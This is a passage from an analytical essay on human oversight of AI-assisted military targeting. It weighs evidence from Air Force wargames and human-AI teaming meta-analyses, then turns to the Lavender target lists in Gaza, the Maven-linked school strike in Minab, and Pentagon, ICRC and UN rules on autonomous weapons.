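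The second, in July, matched weapons to targets. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that the software's error rate was on a par with people's. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were sound, and he said that a single correction would have raised that above 90 per cent. If 30 per cent of 6,000 solutions were unsound, an officer would have to find 1,800 in an hour to catch them all. The programs ranked their suggestions, so the error rate among the top few matters most, but the Air Force has not given that figure.

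Major General Robert Claude was more cautious in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He recalled that an algorithm produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. But the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable", he said. One was to use a weapon with an infrared seeker in cloudy weather. Claude's times imply that the machine was 120 times as fast as people, while Ohlund said it was 16 times as fast. They may have been measuring different things, but outsiders can't tell without a published method.

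The third exercise, in September 2025, also included Canadian and British personnel. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official account, that people took about 19 minutes to produce plans, 48 per cent of which were workable. The best software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of its plans were workable.

Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had chosen problems outside the crews' normal training, such as protecting a drifting warship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no electronic warfare experience. Everyone received about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents, which the software retained but people forgot under pressure. The company with the best result had reformatted all the data beforehand.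 None of the tools was ready for operational use, and drawing up options is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

The comparison also sets the best of several programs against typical human performance. It doesn't measure how well an officer would plan with the software, which is how the Air Force intends to use it. The experiment with rectangles gives reason to worry that a planner whose own plans work half the time could easily make a program's plans worse by editing them, unless she knows which of its mistakes to look for.

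Later exercises combined several tools. In a May 2026 exercise, programs from different companies identified and categorised objects in incoming information, matched weapons to them and drew up plans. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*, a captain said his team could finish five or six tasks in the time one had taken. Analysis of the results was still under way. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* describes another exercise, in which a member of the US Space Force led the crew and the rules of engagement changed partway through. The exercise's research lead said a good human-machine team can free some of an operator's attention. Neither account gives error rates.

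The exercises provide strong evidence that software can plan faster than people, and some evidence that it can plan better on unfamiliar problems. They have produced no public count of wrongful attacks. A plan is workable if it would succeed tactically, so even a plan to bomb a hospital could be workable.

### Does the pair beat the better of the two?

Most studies compare people who have a machine's help with people who do not. To divide initiative based on evidence, we also need to know whether the pair does better than the machine alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined this question in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 370 measured effects from many fields. On average, pairs did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Pairs tended to outperform the person alone when the person was the stronger of the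 two, but to do worse than the machine alone when the machine was stronger.

Most of that research used older AI, such as programs that sort images or predict risks. In October 2026 the same three researchers published a new analysis restricted to generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 1,955 effects from 420 papers, nearly all of them new:

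| Comparison | 2024, mostly older AI | 2026, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The figures are in standard deviations. If results follow the usual bell curve, +0.53 means that a randomly chosen result from a human-machine pair is better than one from a person alone about 65 per cent of the time. At −0.35, the pair's result is better than one from the better of the two working alone only about 40 per cent of the time. Generative AI has not closed this second gap, but it may not have widened it, because the two analyses cover different tasks and their margins of error overlap.

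The comparison with the better party probably overstates the pair's loss, because every score includes some luck and picking the higher of two scores tends to pick the luckier one. The figure also uses only 171 of the 1,955 effects, because few experimenters had tested the AI by itself. Results varied widely between studies. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and people checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

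Even so, adding a person to a good machine doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Two analyses of almost entirely different studies support this, as do the results of the students who did worse than their accurate machine. The point probably applies even more to newer models. Peer review takes months, so these papers mostly tested models weaker than the best of late 2026, and a stronger model more often outperforms the person.

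The relevant comparison depends on what law or policy allows. If a machine may attack on its own, adding a person is worthwhile only if the human-machine pair outperforms the machine. If a person must make the decision, the comparison is between people with and without the aid, and on average people do better with it. A government can therefore accept the evidence that pairs underperform good machines and still require a human decision, but it should justify that requirement on principle, not by claiming that the human makes the machine more accurate.

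### Designs that might reduce errors

Asking operators to decide before they see the machine's advice is an obvious safeguard. Holbrook's participants and the West Point cadets all decided first, but Holbrook's participants still changed their answers in most cases where the advice differed from them. Neither study included a group that saw the advice first, so deciding first may still have helped.

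The machine's stated confidence changed what the cadets did, but it could not have improved their accuracy, because it was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A confidence score might help if it came from honest testing in similar conditions. For example, an operator who knew that 95 per cent of a program's vehicle labels were correct in daylight, but only 70 per cent at dusk, could trust it by day and rely more on her own evidence at dusk.

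Research outside warfare gives some support for a forced delay. Holbrook and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and others in which making people think for themselves while planning healthy meals reduced their overreliance on AI. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making operators deliberate before the advice appears, or showing it only on request, but they did not test either idea. The gunship crew at Kunduz had time for such a pause, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had very little.

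Explanations are riskier, because one that persuades people may help them when the machine is right and mislead them when it is wrong. In the 2026 meta-analysis, AI helped people more, compared with working alone, when its output came with an explanation. But Kahn and colleagues point to research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding encouraged misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. They found more promise in designs that make people check the machine's output independently.

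Giving the person and the AI different parts of a task was the only arrangement that Vaccaro and colleagues linked to better results relative to both people alone and the better of the person or the AI working alone. In an attack, software might search hours of video for vehicles while an officer found out who was using them and why. The link might be a coincidence, since the researchers examined many features of the studies and the studies differed in other ways. But it fits Douer and Meyer's finding that people contribute most when they bring evidence the machine lacks.

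### From the screen to the battlefield

The participants in these experiments were mostly students, online volunteers and cadets, and the stakes were a few points or a small prize. Holbrook's participants took the deaths seriously enough to hesitate before changing an identification from civilian to enemy, but they were in no danger themselves. Fear might make an operator more careful, or more willing to let the machine decide and share the blame. The Navy's tests after the *Vincennes* address some of these limits because they used expert officers in crowded scenarios, but there is no published count of wrongful attacks.

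The rate of bad advice in these experiments is a bigger problem. The robot's advice was random, and about half the suggestions in the aircraft test were wrong. No army would buy a program that unreliable, and operators would treat a good one, which might be wrong once in 100 or 1,000 cases, differently. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Laboratory tests may therefore understate how often people would miss a good machine's rare mistakes. This matches Hawley's argument that people are poor at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right.

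Operators who miss a larger share of a program's mistakes may still let fewer through if the program makes fewer to begin with. Suppose one program mislabels 100 of 1,000 vehicles and its operators catch half of the errors, leaving 50. A better program mislabels only ten, and its operators catch one, leaving nine. The second group looks far more gullible, but less than a fifth as many errors get through. Armies should therefore judge the combination of operator and program by how many mistakes get through, not by how often the operator corrects the machine.

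The aircraft test could also detect only one form of automation bias. It recorded people who accepted a wrong suggestion but not those who failed to act because the machine raised no alarm. In an attack, an operator could make the second error by failing to look for a hospital because the map showed none.

The picture tests also had no enemy trying to deceive the machine. If operators accept nearly every label, an enemy who can make the software mistake a bus for a rocket launcher also deceives the people supervising it. An operator with a separate source, such as a scout who can see the bus, is harder to fool because the enemy has to deceive the scout as well as the software.

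## Target lists made by machines in Gaza and Iran

The people in those experiments each judged a few hundred cases at most, and their mistakes killed no one. In Gaza and Iran, software has helped produce lists of thousands of real targets for officers to approve. Israeli intelligence officers have described Lavender, a system their army used to pick out suspected militants in Gaza after October 2023. The United States used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform powered by the company Palantir, when it attacked Iran in February 2026. On the first morning of that operation, called Epic Fury, missiles destroyed a primary school in the town of Minab and killed at least 157 people.

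### How Lavender scored people

The main account of Lavender is Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting.

By their account, Lavender drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its developers gave it data on known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned what those people had in common, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with another militant or often changing phones. It then looked for the same features in everyone else and gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100. Officers chose the score above which a person counted as a suspected militant, so the length of the list depended on their choice. At its peak, the list held about 37,000 names.

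Early in the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 per cent of the people named belonged to the armed groups. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. The people wrongly listed included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, men who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned.

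An officer still had to approve each name. One told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each and handled dozens a day. He mainly checked that the target was a man, because the armed wings have no women. He called his role a "stamp of approval". Another program then alerted the army when the man went home, and aircraft often bombed him there. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

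Lavender therefore proposed names and officers formally approved them, but in practice the officers' role was closer to vetoing any target who turned out to be a woman. Abraham gives no count of refusals, but if the officers checked little besides sex, they must have refused very few men.

### The army's denial and the later evidence

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people soldiers could attack. It said analysts had to examine every target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

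A lecture given in 2023, before the war, makes the first part of that denial hard to accept. An officer who led AI work in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, told an audience at Tel Aviv University about a tool that learned from known militants and ranked other people by their resemblance to them. He stressed that people made the final decisions. The army had evidently built the kind of software it later said it did not use. But the lecture is not evidence of how officers used the software after October 2023, which is where the six officers and the army disagree most sharply.

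Human Rights Watch reviewed Lavender and three other Israeli military tools in September 2024, relying on official statements, material the military had published, press reports and interviews. It could not test Lavender's error rate from this material, but it warned that the tools could lead soldiers to attack civilians unlawfully. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued on the first day of the war had let officers endanger up to 20 civilians per strike, including when the target was an ordinary fighter. This reporting supports what Abraham's sources said about bystanders, and the military acknowledged that it had changed its rules.

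In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database of militants. It listed about 8,900 as dead or probably dead by May 2025, when Gaza's health ministry had counted some 53,000 deaths. The military disputed the figures, and some of the other dead were presumably fighters whom the database did not name, but the comparison still suggests that civilians made up most of the dead. This could happen even if 90 per cent of the names on a target list were correct, because a bomb that kills a militant at home may also kill his family and neighbours.

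None of this evidence tests the 90 per cent or 20-second figures, which still rest on what a few anonymous officers told one journalist. The officers were describing their own conduct unfavourably, which is some reason to believe them.

### What list size and error rates do to the total

Three numbers determine how many people an army wrongly approves for attack:

wrongful approvals = names on the list × share that are wrong × share of wrong names that the approver misses

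The table starts from the reported figures for Lavender and changes one number at a time. It is based on the assumption that one in 20 wrongly listed people is a woman, so an officer who checks only that the target is male would catch 5 per cent of the errors.

| Names on the list | Share wrong | Share of errors caught | Wrongful approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37,000 | 10% | None | 3,700 |
| 37,000 | 10% | 5% | About 3,500 |
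| 37,000 | 10% | 70% | About 1,100 |
| 37,000 | 1% | 5% | About 350 |
| 3,700 | 10% | 5% | About 350 |

These figures count approvals rather than deaths, since the army did not find and attack everyone on the list. The last two rows have the same result because the longer list has a tenth of the error rate. If an army uses software that makes a tenth as many mistakes per name to approve ten times as many names, it wrongly approves as many people as before. Civilians are no safer, although the army also finds many more real fighters, which it may value highly.

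Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that a system that proposes targets produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. If the analysts had been wrong about one target in ten and the machine about one in 100, the analysts would have made five errors a year and the machine one a day. Kochavi also said that the army attacked half of the machine's targets. This is the closest public figure to a rate at which officers rejected the machine's proposals, but they may have skipped the other half because aircraft were busy or the targets had moved.

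The names added last to a list may also be less reliable than the average error rate suggests. Suppose the 20,000 people with the highest scores include 1,000 mistakes, or 5 per cent. Officers then lower the threshold and add 17,000 names, of which 2,700 are wrong. The whole list is still 90 per cent correct, but about 16 per cent of the added names are wrong. An officer who wants to be at least 90 per cent sure before an attack could accept the first group but should reject the second. She would need to be more certain if the attack was also likely to kill a family.

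A list can be this unreliable even if the software rarely mistakes a civilian for a fighter. If 3,700 names on Lavender's list were wrong, it had misclassified about one in 600 of Gaza's more than two million civilians. That rate would sound excellent in a test report, but, as with Patriot and friendly aircraft, civilians so outnumber fighters that even a low error rate fills a tenth of the list.

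The 90 per cent figure is uncertain. A sample of 400 names would leave a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so the full list could have contained between 2,600 and 4,800 mistakes. The staff who checked the sample presumably also relied on the army's intelligence. If that intelligence attributed a phone to the wrong man, the checker could easily have repeated the software's mistake and marked the name as correct.

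More careful checking would have taken far more labour, but it was possible. At 20 seconds each, one officer could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At half an hour each, the work would take 18,500 hours, or a little over three weeks for 100 analysts working eight-hour days. Half an hour might not be enough to catch 70 per cent of the errors, the share in the third row of the table, and a fighter may move while an analyst is reading his file. Even so, the size of the list does not seem to have forced anyone to decide in 20 seconds. Commanders chose how many people to assign and how quickly they wanted the names.

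### How missiles came to hit a school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, southern Iran, stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The school building had once been part of the base. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian casualties, collected much of the journalists' reporting on the school. NPR reviewed satellite images that show a wall between the school and the base by 2016. Reuters found that the school's website had dozens of photographs of its pupils, and that playground markings were visible from space in the months before the attack.

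The war's first strikes hit Iran on the morning of 28 February, and the school began sending its pupils home. Many parents had half an hour's notice or less. A teacher in the yard recalled that the first missile struck at about 11:16 and a second less than a minute later. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* counts three missiles, but a UN fact-finding mission counted two. The mission and Airwars both put the dead at 157 or more, including 123 children. Nobody would have had time to see where the first missile landed at Minab and stop the second, whereas a phone call could still have ended the attack at Kunduz while the gunship was firing.

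The evidence is strongly against President Trump's claim that Iran had probably hit the school. Specialists identified the remains of a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States, among the parties to the war, is known to possess. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that accurate guided weapons had hit the site, not stray ones. American officials told reporters within days that their forces were probably responsible.

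Those officials also explained why. The New York Times reported in March, citing people briefed on the military's preliminary investigation, that officers at US Central Command had worked out the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data. Ali and Stewart (2026) reported the same explanation for Reuters in *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* recounts that a source told CNN the data was "obviously old info" and that analysts had not managed to update everything before the attack.

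The fullest description of the Minab school strike comes from a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes' summary, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility, and no specialist in civilian harm assessed the site beforehand. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, adds from Bloomberg's reporting that an analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database, and that Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one.

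As at Kunduz, someone in the American military had correctly identified the building, but the information did not reach the people who needed it.

### What the official findings settle

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the incident "correlated with a US strike", but he would not say the United States was at fault. He also described the school as an active IRGC base. Representative Jason Crow asked in October for a release date. Bloomberg then reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

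The UN mission's report of 17 September is therefore the most authoritative public finding. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Minab and in a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof in a criminal court. Press accounts disagree on the charge. The Associated Press story *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), published by Naharnet, quotes the mission as finding "indiscriminate attacks", while EconoTimes quotes it as finding that the attackers had targeted a civilian object.

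In *UN Report*, an article for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, Anzalone (2026) reports that the mission concluded the Americans had aimed at the school building, and had not hit it by accident while attacking the base next door. This does not contradict the reports of outdated data, because an officer who believes that a school is a barracks can deliberately aim a missile at it. The finding does not establish what the people who chose and approved the target believed.

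### What part Maven played

Maven combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff turn it into lists of proposed targets. Bloomberg's sources said the school was among the sites Maven recommended for attack on the first day.

Maven may not have caused the strike. The false label was in the military's records before Maven used them, and officers with a paper list and the same records could have chosen the same building. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed the analysts who build target lists years in advance. It also argued that AI probably would not have made this mistake, because it can process far more satellite images and public information than people can.

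A well-designed program might have caught the error, since software is good at comparing old and new images of a building and searching for its name online. But the program in use apparently did not flag it. According to Bloomberg's sources, some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and some expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was "not responsible for the underlying data" or for finding its deficiencies, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company later added a function that looks for reasons to disqualify a target and for errors that human reviewers missed.

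If both accounts are accurate, the officers thought the software was checking the intelligence, while its maker thought that was the officers' job. Nobody would then have asked whether the label was still true, because the machine had raised no alarm. This would be the form of automation bias that the aircraft test could not detect.

Speed may also have contributed. Bloomberg reported that Maven cut the time needed to work on proposed target lists from hours in earlier conflicts to minutes. The faster pace did harm only if staff would otherwise have used those hours to look at newer pictures of the school, and no public evidence shows that they would have. The analysts had not corrected the record in about ten years of working without Maven's deadlines.

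The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators were examining whether AI models or other data-processing tools were to blame. It added that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. The investigators have not yet published their findings. From what is known, the error came from old data, Maven passed it on, and excessive trust in Maven may have made the last check less likely to catch it. This evidence does not show that AI chose the school or that it played no part.

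### Who approved the strike, and how quickly

| | Lavender in Gaza | The school in Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposed | Software scored people, and officers set the threshold | Officers worked from old intelligence records, and Maven reportedly recommended the site |
| Who approved | Intelligence officers | Nobody has been publicly identified |
| Time for approval | About 20 seconds a name, by one officer's account | Unknown |
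| Refusals | No published count | No published count |

David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October 2026 that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab. This was his own assessment, not a finding, but it is probably right, since Bloomberg also described Maven as informing a process that people controlled. However, the fact that a person made the decision would not establish what they saw or how long they had to decide.

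The pace of the campaign gives only a rough idea of how long officers spent approving each target. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One officer approving them all in that time would have had 86 seconds for each, while fifty officers sharing the work would have had more than an hour for each. Planners had also prepared many targets long before the war, so some approvals may have come weeks earlier. Nobody outside the military can work out the actual time per target without knowing how many officers approved them and when.

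More time would not have helped an approver who looked only at the same records. Suppose 1,000 targets include ten civilian buildings that the database labels as military. An officer who compares each target with the database will approve all ten, whether she takes 20 seconds or a day. A second officer with recent satellite images might catch eight of the ten. The share of errors caught, which is what matters in the formula, depends at least as much on new information as on time.

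The cuts to the civilian-harm team removed people who might have supplied such information. If a proper review of each target took half an hour, ten people could have covered 1,000 targets in five ten-hour days, and one person would have needed 50. The team may never have been meant to review every target, but a military that wanted to could have done so with a small staff, especially since, unlike the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, it was choosing the day the war would start.

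After a month, 13,000 targets had been struck. In July, Cooper reportedly told his superiors that the list was mostly exhausted. An army that judges itself by the number of strikes will then be tempted to accept weaker targets, just as lowering Lavender's threshold would add less certain names. No public evidence shows whether Central Command accepted weaker targets.

### The September hearing

On 16 September 2026, the day before the UN mission's findings appeared, the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI and human rights. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses worried about software that shapes a decision to strike while leaving a person formally responsible for it.

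Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could recognise a bad recommendation and intervene before it did harm. She said that in many situations the person making the final decision lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the machine. She cited Ukraine, where she said AI had cut some decisions from hours to minutes.

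Mysyshyn was describing a general danger, and her testimony is not evidence of what happened at Minab. But it shows that an investigator there would need to ask whether the approver lacked time, or had time but no way of learning that the building was a school. An extra hour would fix only the first problem.

Lewis, who studied civilian casualties in earlier American wars, told O'Connor that in his experience such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that merely copies existing military tasks "can speed up that type of error". He thought it mattered less whether a human or a machine made the decision than whether anyone checked the result afterwards. He also said that armed forces rarely ask for features that protect civilians, and so do not get them. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to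 confirm that targets are legitimate, and that design flaws can do outsized damage when software assembles so much of the intelligence.

### Cooked apples

Armies often blame a few bad apples when their soldiers kill civilians. Kate Devitt's *Bad, Mad, and Cooked* (2022) extends the metaphor. Bad apples commit war crimes. Mad apples are in no state to be responsible for what they do. Cooked apples are good people whom an army has put in an untenable position, for instance by letting AI make the real decisions while still holding them responsible.

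The officer who had 20 seconds for each name could not read the intelligence, correct the threshold or slow the queue. If he approved 50 names a day from a list that was 10 per cent wrong, about five would be people who should not have been on it, and he could not tell from his screen which five. But his approval is on record, so an inquiry into who authorised a particular strike might identify him first.

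Devitt draws here on the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone". A human operator can absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the system and its designers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Devitt adds that such operators may also become detached from what they are doing, or suffer moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something they believe was wrong.

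One objection is that the idea could excuse everybody. The officer knew that he was barely checking, and may have known the error rate. He could have complained or asked for another post. After border police massacred villagers at Kafr Qasim, an Israeli military court held in 1958 that soldiers must refuse a manifestly unlawful order. But that rule suits an order that any decent person would recognise as criminal. Each name on Lavender's list was probably a militant's, and an officer who refused one at random would have had a nine in ten chance of sparing a real fighter. The wrong came from approving thousands of names with almost no check.

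It seems fairer to divide the blame according to how much power each person had. The approver is responsible for what he could have noticed and for not objecting to a procedure he knew was not a real check. The commanders who set the threshold, the pace and the permitted number of bystander deaths are responsible for the rest, which is most of it. On this view, when commanders make it harder for the approver to review targets properly, responsibility shifts from him to them.

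Minab is harder to judge because nobody outside the Pentagon knows who approved the strike. If the officer had a minute and a screen that labelled the building as an IRGC facility, she could not reasonably have caught the error either, but if she had a day and an internet connection, she was careless. A researcher for Human Rights Watch asked whether those responsible *should* have known about the school, a question that applies to the institution as well as the officer. If a web search takes five minutes, searching for all 1,000 of the first day's targets would have taken about 83 hours of work, and the target lists had existed for years.

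Devitt wants armies to look for such conditions before anyone dies. She proposes that researchers who interview operators about their past decisions also ask about responsibility, and that armies assess AI targeting as they would a hazardous workplace, looking for features that overload people or harm them psychologically. However, operators might be reluctant to tell their employer that their approvals mean nothing.

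An army could also measure how much room approvers have to catch errors. In an exercise, testers could add 100 targets that they knew to be civilian to a realistic list, and have officers review it at the normal pace with the normal information. If the officers refused five of the planted targets, they would have caught 5 per cent of the errors, regardless of how much human judgment the rules required. Testers could then double the time or supply fresh satellite images, and see which change raised that percentage more. The planted targets would have to be as convincing as the school in Minab, which was listed as a military site in an official record.

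## Rules that fix the human role in advance

The main rules on autonomous weapons set in advance what people must do or what machines may not do, whereas exercises with planted targets would measure how well officers check. The Pentagon has had such a rule since 2012. By 2026, the Red Cross was promoting a stricter one, and governments were negotiating over another at the United Nations. The AI company Anthropic tried to set its own and ended up in court against the Pentagon.

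### The Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Every weapon it covers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The directive does not define "appropriate". According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials say the right level varies with the weapon and the kind of fighting, and even between functions of the same weapon. They also say that judgment does not mean manual control. A commander can exercise it by deciding when, where and why to release a weapon that then finds its own targets, and a person may not have to approve each one.

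The directive is more precise about testing. Developers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask for further instructions. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and switch it off, and testers must check the software again after changes. But the directive sets no maximum rate of wrongful attacks, so the officials who read the results decide what is good enough.

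The directive requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them. It exempts weapons that attack only targets a person has selected. It also exempts supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against sudden or massed attacks, provided they do not target people. Patriot's automatic mode would probably fall under that second exemption, despite its record in 2003. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

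The Pentagon's directive comes close to dividing initiative according to evidence, because a weapon that does well enough in tests may receive the power to select and attack targets. Its weakness is that the developers, testers and reviewers all answer to the Pentagon, and the defence secretary can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. Congress has required the Pentagon to report any change to the directive within 30 days and to submit annual reports on the autonomous weapons it approves, which gives legislators some chance to object.

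### The Autonomous Warfare Command

In July 2026, Tan argued that the Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons needed an update but not an overhaul. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has started to revise the directive that contains them. Related policies were already changing. In June, President Trump told the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

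*媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relays a Western report on the Pentagon's new targeting doctrine. According to this second-hand account, people initiate actions under the present rules, but the doctrine describes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. If "control" there means being able to stop the machine, people would go from approving attacks to vetoing them.

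On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also set up its own component. Under a 30 November memorandum, which Vincent (2026) describes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin operating by 1 October. Such a command needs legislation, but the officials in charge wrote that if Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

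Vincent's list of milestones does not include a revision of Directive 3000.09. The command's approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, which will strain a review procedure that depends on careful testing. If 50 drone designs each received a software update every month, testers would have 600 new versions a year to check. They could group similar updates or automate much of the work, but the Pentagon would also be tempted to treat more cases as urgent and waive the review.

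### The Red Cross and weapons that target people

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for international humanitarian law, wants a treaty with firmer limits. It would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, whose effects users cannot adequately foresee, and anti-personnel ones, which select and attack human beings. It does not seek to ban all autonomous weapons, its lawyer Laurent Gisel told Al-Monitor (2026). For the others, ICRC (2026) proposes limits on the types of target and on the duration, scale and area of operation.

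The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contains the organisation's preferred wording, under which states could not develop or use a weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or one whose target profile represents people. The quoted phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that banned those mines. The prohibition would cover a sentry gun that fires at anyone who approaches and a drone that searches for soldiers, but not a drone that searches for tanks, even though tanks usually have people in them.

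The same paper would allow autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships. A civilian bus, by contrast, is a lawful target only while it carries troops. Suppose scouts report 20 tanks and 20 buses full of soldiers, and the weapons arrive hours later, when half the buses are carrying civilians again. Weapons that attack everything on the list would hit ten civilian buses, which restricting them to tanks would prevent.

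Whether performance data could justify relaxing these rules depends on the reason for each. A developer could show through tests that a weapon's effects are predictable, which would take it outside the ban on unpredictable weapons. ICRC (2022) bases the ban on targeting people on ethical concern for humanity and on the legal protection of civilians and of fighters who are wounded or surrendering. The legal ground is partly a forecast, since the ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations. That forecast would be less convincing if a machine proved better than soldiers at recognising surrender in realistic trials. But the ICRC also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire the weapons, and better recognition of surrender would not reduce that danger.

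The ethical argument doesn't depend on results. In *The machines must not choose who dies*, a guest article on the ICRC's blog, Owuamanam (2026) states this more starkly than the ICRC does. He sets aside arguments about accuracy and says that ending a life "requires a conscience". The proposed treaty wording doesn't depend on results either, because it would apply "in all circumstances", with no exception for a machine that has performed well.

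The ban would also not cover Lavender, which was a decision aid and not an autonomous weapon. A treaty could therefore stop a drone from choosing one soldier to attack without restricting a program that proposes thousands of people as targets for officers to approve.

### Two more years of talks in Geneva

The ICRC addressed its paper to government experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The experts had been working on a set of rules since 2024. Their draft report of July 2026 would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It calls for human judgement and control and sets out four groups of practical measures to achieve them. Weapons would have to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and states would test them in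 realistic and varied conditions.

The ICRC called the draft a strong enough basis for a treaty but regretted that it had no ban on weapons that target people and that the experts had dropped an earlier provision limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. Without those provisions, much of the text restates duties that already bind attackers. It would still help by clarifying what those duties mean for a machine. At present, two governments can both accept the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants but disagree about whether it requires explainable software.

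The treaty's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a rulebook. By the time the meeting ended on 21 November, the members had agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 but had not committed to making it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

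The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and prevented formal negotiations all week, as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, drawing on reports by Politico and NPR. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two European diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts. Several of the countries that had pushed hardest for rules softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

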